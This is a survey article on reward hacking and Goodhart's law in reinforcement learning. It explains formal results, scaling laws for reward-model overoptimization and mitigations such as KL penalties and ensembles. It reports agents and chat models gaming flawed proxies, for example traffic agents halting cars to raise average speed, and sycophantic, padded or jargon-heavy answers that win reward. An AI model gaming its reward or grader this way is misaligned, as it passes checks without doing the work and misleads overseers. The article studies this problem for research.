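Suppose an image generator has ten units of effort to divide between a picture's looks, *a*, and its match to the prompt, *p*, so that *a* + *p* = 10. The true value of a picture is √*a* + √*p*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The generator starts with 2 units on looks and 8 on the prompt, and its developers reward looks alone.

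| Looks (a), the proxy reward | Prompt match (p) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the proxy works well. Looks are scarce, and an extra unit of looks adds about twice as much value as the lost unit of prompt match takes away. At an even split the two effects cancel, and after that every step towards looks costs more than it brings. Training ends at 3.16, the lowest value of any split, although the proxy reward is now five times what it was. (Experiments with real image generators show a similar trade.)

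The loss in this example depends on the square roots. If the true value were simply a + p, every split would be worth 10, and losing the prompt match would not lower the true value. For this reason, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their first result does not necessarily mean a bad outcome.

Their second result gives the conditions for one. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.) Under this condition, any proxy that omits an attribute eventually leads to an outcome worse than any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs are the typical reasons the condition holds. In the toy case, the prompt match can't fall below zero, so the damage stops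 at 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because well-being is hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, the total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

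One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute omitted from the proxy. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to protect many things that nobody had told it about. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. In the toy case, somebody who checked the pictures would reward looks only up to the even split. The proof that updating works assumes that the robot never wastes resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people check.

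*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose training covers all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies exist even then.

### Proxies that are always safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the assumption of competing resources and looked for proxies that are safe to optimise in any environment, however training proceeds. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return.

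A constant proxy is unhackable, because no policy can raise its return. So is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The main theorem is that there are no others, as long as policies can choose their actions at random with any probabilities. (The paper's abstract is looser and mentions only the constant case.)

The reason is that expected returns can be averaged. Suppose the best policy earns 10 on both rewards and the worst earns 0 on both. Flipping a weighted coin at the start to choose between them gives a mixture that earns the same expected return on both rewards, anywhere from 0 to 10 depending on the weight. If the mixture plays the best policy 55% of the time, it earns 5.5 on both. Suppose another policy earns 7 on the proxy but 4 on the true reward. Switching from the mixture to this policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy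 is hackable. Here, the proxy is unhackable only if every policy earns the same on both rewards, in which case the two rank all policies identically.

This version of the argument applies only to policies that remember the coin flip. For policies that react only to the current state, Skalse and colleagues give a more technical proof using *visit counts*, which are how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each visit count by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return.

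The theorem holds even if we ignore terrible policies, which training should never produce. It still applies to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, and to policies that hardly ever act at random.

### Three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show how easily leaving something out of the reward can go wrong. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy reward gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

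A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. In this example, omitting rooms is safe as long as they are together worth no more than any single room in the proxy. But the proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If a robot that always cleans only the kitchen switches to cleaning only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.6 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.6.

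Ignoring differences in value is also risky. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point per room, but the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This proxy is unhackable if the robot doesn't act at random. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen alone even though the owner values the kitchen more.

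For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions, adding that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, equally, which makes it constant, or wrongly, which makes it unsafe. The finite result offers limited reassurance because a neural network can adjust its probabilities almost continuously.

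### What the theorem leaves open

Almost every practical proxy is hackable by this definition, including those that work well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty, even though there is no realistic risk of training finding that policy.

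The theorem also does not show how likely training is to reach a bad policy or how bad that policy would be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Some errors in the proxy also do harm without hacking. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a poor output with a middling proxy reward can stall training if that reward is above the current average and the untrained policy produces the output more often than the best one.

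The theorem is a good reason not to trust a proxy without checking the result, though it is only weak evidence that training will end in disaster. Experiments are needed to find out how often training goes wrong. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before release.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulations. They trained agents of different sizes on them, varying the number of adjustable values in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents grew more capable. With four of those five, it fell suddenly at some size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase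 transition*.

| Simulation | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars made no progress.

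Network size was only one measure of capability. Letting the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on one proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Even with a flawed proxy, more capability is not always worse. With the other Riverraid proxy, which rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game.

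The researchers designed the flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hacking happens in practice. The sudden drops are more informative, because a developer who tested only small agents would have seen no sign of them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

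### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall using geometry. A policy's visit counts are a list of numbers, so each policy can be treated as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Two rewards that rank all policies identically point in the same direction, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree.

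Imagine walking across a field. The true reward is how far east you get, and the proxy is the distance east plus the distance north. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to walk north-east, which also raises the true reward. Then you reach a wall that runs two steps north for every step west. For every three steps you follow it northwards, the proxy rises by one point and the true reward falls by one. Pursuing the same proxy now lowers the true reward because the wall blocks the route that raised both.

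When the angle is below 90 degrees, the first part of a path that starts inside the shape improves both rewards. The risk arises when the path reaches a wall, and is smaller when the angle is small. Training tends to follow a similar but not identical path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. This figure also depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, but the experiments show that the true reward can fall without a neural network or a human judge.

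They also derived a rule for when to stop training. A developer first estimates the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training then continues only while each step gains enough proxy reward, relative to the distance moved, that the true reward cannot fall if it lies within that angle of the proxy.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. It can therefore do worse than optimising the proxy without restraint, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule no longer guarantees against a fall if the developer underestimates the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

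### Proxies that stop correlating

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how designers choose a proxy. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with success in it. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journey times.

They therefore define a proxy relative to a reference policy, such as human driving or a language model before reward training. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible. For example, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward gives a bad result but does not count as hacking a proxy.

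The correlation breaks down because of the same distribution shift that undermines learned rewards. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a slip road, so this behaviour barely affects the original correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let *r* be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then:

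true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to that pair divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus one.

Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 9, the true gain is at least 0.77. If χ² is 100, the lower bound is −2.6, so the true reward may have fallen by as much as 2.6. Maximising the lower bound means training on the proxy minus a penalty for χ², and a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

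This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. χ² grows much faster when the policy favours something rare. If a policy always produces an output that the reference model produced once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is 6.9 and χ² is 999. For an output that was one in a million, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8, while χ² rises to 999,999. (The new penalty uses the square root of χ², which still rises about thirtyfold.)

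The new penalty also compares the states that the policy and the reference policy reach, whereas the usual one compares only their choice of action in each state. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time acts much like the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

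The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
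| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The insulin result is the most impressive, since the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement there and the new penalty came close to training on the true reward. For the chatbot, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. Each figure also uses the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. The new penalty worked over a wider range of weights, though, so the choice of weight matters less.

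A developer can use the formula to confirm an improvement if the right-hand side is above zero and the estimates of *r* and χ² are sound, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. χ² is hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart.

### The same training run under three definitions

These accounts disagree about when hacking starts. In the budget example, the proxy is hackable before any training under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because an all-looks picture has a higher proxy reward and a lower true value than an even split. Karwowski and colleagues measure the loss from the peak, so the loss starts just after the even split. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a generator that began at around 2 units of looks starts hacking only at around 8, when the true value falls below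 its starting level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

For a developer deciding whether to release a trained model, the comparison with the reference policy is probably the most useful, because the old model is the obvious alternative. But a model can pass this comparison even when stopping training earlier would have been much better, as with a generator that reached an even split and then went on to 7 units of looks.

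The answer also depends on the reference policy. If the generator had started at around 8 units of looks, more looks would already have gone with lower true value, so looks would not have counted as a proxy at all. Something similar happened with the motorway example. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward when they measured it on their own agents' runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under simulated human driving. (They also calculated it differently, which may explain part of the gap.)

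All three definitions take the true reward as given, but researchers can disagree about which reward is the true one. In Pan and colleagues' insulin simulation, the true reward is the patient's expected costs and the proxy is medical risk. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and treated saving money on insulin as the flaw.

### Does "proxy compression" add anything?

Wang and colleagues propose a broader account, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. People care about many features of an output, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses them into one score. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then get the same score. The hypothesis attributes hacking to three forces: this compression, optimisation that pushes the policy towards outputs whose flaws the evaluator misses, and *co-adaptation*, in which the policy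 and the evaluator adjust to each other during training.

Knowing that a reward compresses a task into a score does little to predict whether it will be hacked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can perfectly preserve the ranking a task needs. A constant reward is the most compressed, and it gives a policy nothing to exploit. Hacking depends on whether the score reverses the ranking of outputs that training can reach, which the earlier accounts already cover more precisely.

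Pan and colleagues, and Karwowski and colleagues, had already described the second force, but Wang and colleagues add that policies move into blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. If so, training should favour whichever high-scoring output is easiest to learn, and a fabricated proof is usually easier to learn than a valid one. None of the three definitions accounts for difficulty, so this is a real addition, though it would be more useful with a way to measure difficulty before training.

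The accounts disagree most clearly about co-adaptation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their assumptions, updating the proxy can keep improving the outcome, whereas Wang and colleagues expect that repeated adjustment will often stabilise blind spots instead of removing them. In Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, fresh comparisons removed the exploits that frozen reward models allowed, which supports updating. But those comparisons came from people or from the game score, and an evaluator that shares the policy's weaknesses might do worse.

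Wang and colleagues also expect exploits to escalate as policies become more capable, from exploiting surface features such as length, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the evaluator, to interfering with the tests or sensors. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some support. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. But Wang and colleagues put camera-angle tricks at the highest of their four levels, and the policy controlling the simulated robot hand that hovered between the object and the camera used such a trick even though it was not a large model.

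## How the gap grows with optimisation

The formal accounts explain why the true reward can fall, but a developer also needs to know how soon it will fall for a particular reward model. Measuring this with people is expensive because each point on the curve takes many judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues' curve for summaries had only a few points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model instead of human judges.

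### A model in place of the judges

This stand-in, the *gold reward model*, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Gao and colleagues treated its score as the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller *proxy reward models*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both scores throughout. Because the gold model could score as many answers as they liked, they could plot how both scores changed over the whole course of optimisation.

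The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The gold model's labels were also always consistent with each other, unlike those of human judges.

### Two curves

The researchers optimised the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This changes which answers come out without any training, and a larger *n* means more optimisation. Its KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula, using the natural logarithm:

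KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ten samples give a KL of 1.4 and a thousand give 5.9, so each tenfold increase eventually adds about 2.3. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the formula is, strictly speaking, an upper bound on the KL.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely follows this curve:

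gain = d(α − βd)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | KL | Samples (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

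The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Taking 22,000 samples goes far past the peak but would still keep three quarters of the maximum gain, so with best-of-n sampling the main drawback of overshooting is often the wasted computation.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. Predicting new results is better evidence for a formula than fitting old ones, since a flexible enough formula can fit almost any curve.

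For reinforcement learning, a different formula worked better:

gain = d(α − β log d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7 (a KL of 7.4) and disappears when *d* is about 7.4 (a KL of 55). This curve always returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

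The same KL corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach a given reward, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and some of those changes have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

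### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak is sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

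Policy size made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores, which was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both policies also peaked at almost the same KL, though the larger one gained less because it started from a higher gold score. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, more capable agents often did worse by the true reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result that also suggests larger policies do not over-optimise more. In methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

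Surprisingly, adding the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how much the policy changes at each step, which may already have some of the same effect as the penalty.

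Their formula also gives an estimate of how much new labels help. If developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gain rises by β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in later experiments, where retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time.

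### Selecting for error

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is statistical and appears even when a reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose a policy writes six answers, and each answer's proxy score is its true value plus a random error.

| Answer | True value | Error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| E | 2 | −2 | 0 |
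| F | 1 | +1 | 2 |

The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true values, so the true values and the proxy scores both average 3.5. Answer B has the highest proxy score. It appears to be 3.5 points better than average but is really 1.5 points better, and the other 2 points are error. An answer is more likely to have the top score if its error is positive, so choosing the top score selects for positive errors as well as good answers.

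If the true values and the errors are independent and follow bell curves (normal distributions), the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. When the variances are equal, half the gain is real. This share stays the same however hard one selects, so the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. Random error of this sort can make a reward model overestimate the true reward, but it can't explain cases where the true reward falls as the proxy rises.

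### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, covers both problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can make it fail.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the selection of errors shown in the table above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. Every inexact measure has this problem, but a coach who knows how loose the correlation is can allow for it.

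*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Gao and colleagues suggest that answer length could work like this in a language model. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are so long that the extra words no longer help.

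In *causal Goodhart*, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Length can fail as a measure of how informative an answer is in the same way, because informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

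Gao and colleagues think regressional Goodhart makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy from the start, which affects α. They attribute the later fall in gold reward, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. They didn't expect adversarial effects because they thought the models they tested in 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

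### The best policy under a KL penalty

Whether a KL penalty can control these errors depends on how common very large errors are. The reason lies in the formula for the best policy under the penalty, which the earlier worked examples used in words:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability of output *y* under the reference model, *r*(y) is the output's proxy reward, and β is again the weight of the penalty, not Gao and colleagues' coefficient. *Z* is the rescaling factor, the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs.

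To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for *r*(y) and substitute the result into the penalised objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes:

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second part subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* gives the highest possible value.

If high scores become rare faster than e^(r(y)/β) grows, as they do when rewards follow a bell curve, *Z* is finite and a best policy exists. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. *Z* is then infinite and there is no best policy, because for every policy, another scores higher on the penalised objective.

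*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what can go wrong in this case. Suppose a policy keeps almost all of its old behaviour but produces an exploit with a proxy reward of *t* just often enough to raise its average reward by about 10 points. The table gives the KL divergence for two assumptions about how often the reference model produces such an exploit.

| Score of the exploit (t) | How often the policy produces it | KL if the reference probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the reference probability is e^(−t²/2) (light tail) |
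|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

More extreme exploits require more KL when the tail is light and less when it is heavy. With a heavy tail, the policy can gain unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL. In the last row, 99.9% of its outputs are the same as before, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, which overstates the result. The policy ends up no better than the reference model despite its enormous proxy reward.

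The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a fixed penalty weight would let both the reward and the KL grow. Capping the reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new flaw. For example, real profits in share trading are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

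### When the errors have light tails

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty can raise the true reward to any level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or does harm.

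The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. They scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for inputs that the model would score too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, so a worse exploit may exist.

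If the tails are light, the theorem seems to imply that Gao and colleagues' gold scores should never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors were not independent of the true reward. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, yet optimisation achieves nothing. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The largest upward errors then give some mediocre answers higher scores than the best answers receive.

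The earlier example of a reward model that overrates nonsense has a similar dependence, since the model misjudges only the worst outputs. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and compare their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested such *ensembles* of five reward models, all trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (for example, half the variance of the scores).

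| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Taking the mean ranks an answer that one model overrates above the good answer. The other two methods rank it below the good answer, but no method in the table guards against an answer that all five models overrate.

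Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and in some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With these noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, optimising the mean score still led to over-optimisation, while the two cautious methods showed none at up to 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

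Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five language models, each first pretrained separately on a large body of text. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

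Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. On one summarising task, such an ensemble's choice from 64 summaries beat the original policy's summary 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning appeared greater when a different language model was the judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their mistakes.

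Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. A policy trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

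Averaging doesn't remove these errors because all the models learned them from the same data. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model learned that length is good and none learned when a summary is too long. Far from the training data, the models can all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement then makes the score look reliable. This may explain why ensembles did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Much of the error there came from labels reversed at random, which leads to mistakes that differ between models.

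Ensembles that need less computation have similar benefits. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three separate outputs performed about as well as three full reward models. But outputs that share most of a network are more likely to make the same errors, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work that stresses the need for diverse reward signals.

### Later tests of the curves

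The rise and fall has since appeared in settings where the true reward isn't another reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As the number of samples grew, the share of correct answers rose and then fell. The share kept rising when the researchers lowered the scores of answers unlike the typical ones. This method can detect unfamiliar outputs even when several reward models would agree about them.

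*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The more candidate actions there were, the more the selection favoured those whose scores were too high. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the fall is inevitable, and reports that tuning how strongly to select for high scores works significantly better than ordinary best-of-n.

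Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the formula for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. The *K* part explains the square root in Gao and colleagues' curves, because the best of *n* draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is close to ln *n*. The log *M* part applies because *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers, and a policy can't do better than pick the best answer it has information about.

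The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41%. Developers can also use the formula as a rule for letting the KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because going further risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward for their smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for that proxy, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger ones. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

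One recent result suggests that the early part of training is not always safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, at an estimated KL below 0.01. That test was small, but on a larger one of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original's errors. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

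## Language models and agents that game their graders

The legal model's longer answers and extra jargon are typical of how chat models exploit learned rewards. A person comparing two answers can see how each one reads but often can't check whether it is right. Reward models can therefore learn to favour long, agreeable and confident answers. The likely results are padding, flattery (*sycophancy*) and confident false statements. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy and *hallucination* (inventing facts), so developers can apparently reduce these problems.

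Training can also reward habits that are harder to foresee. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a reward model to give the chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used the trained models' answers to train new models, which spread the habit.

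### From ratings to tests

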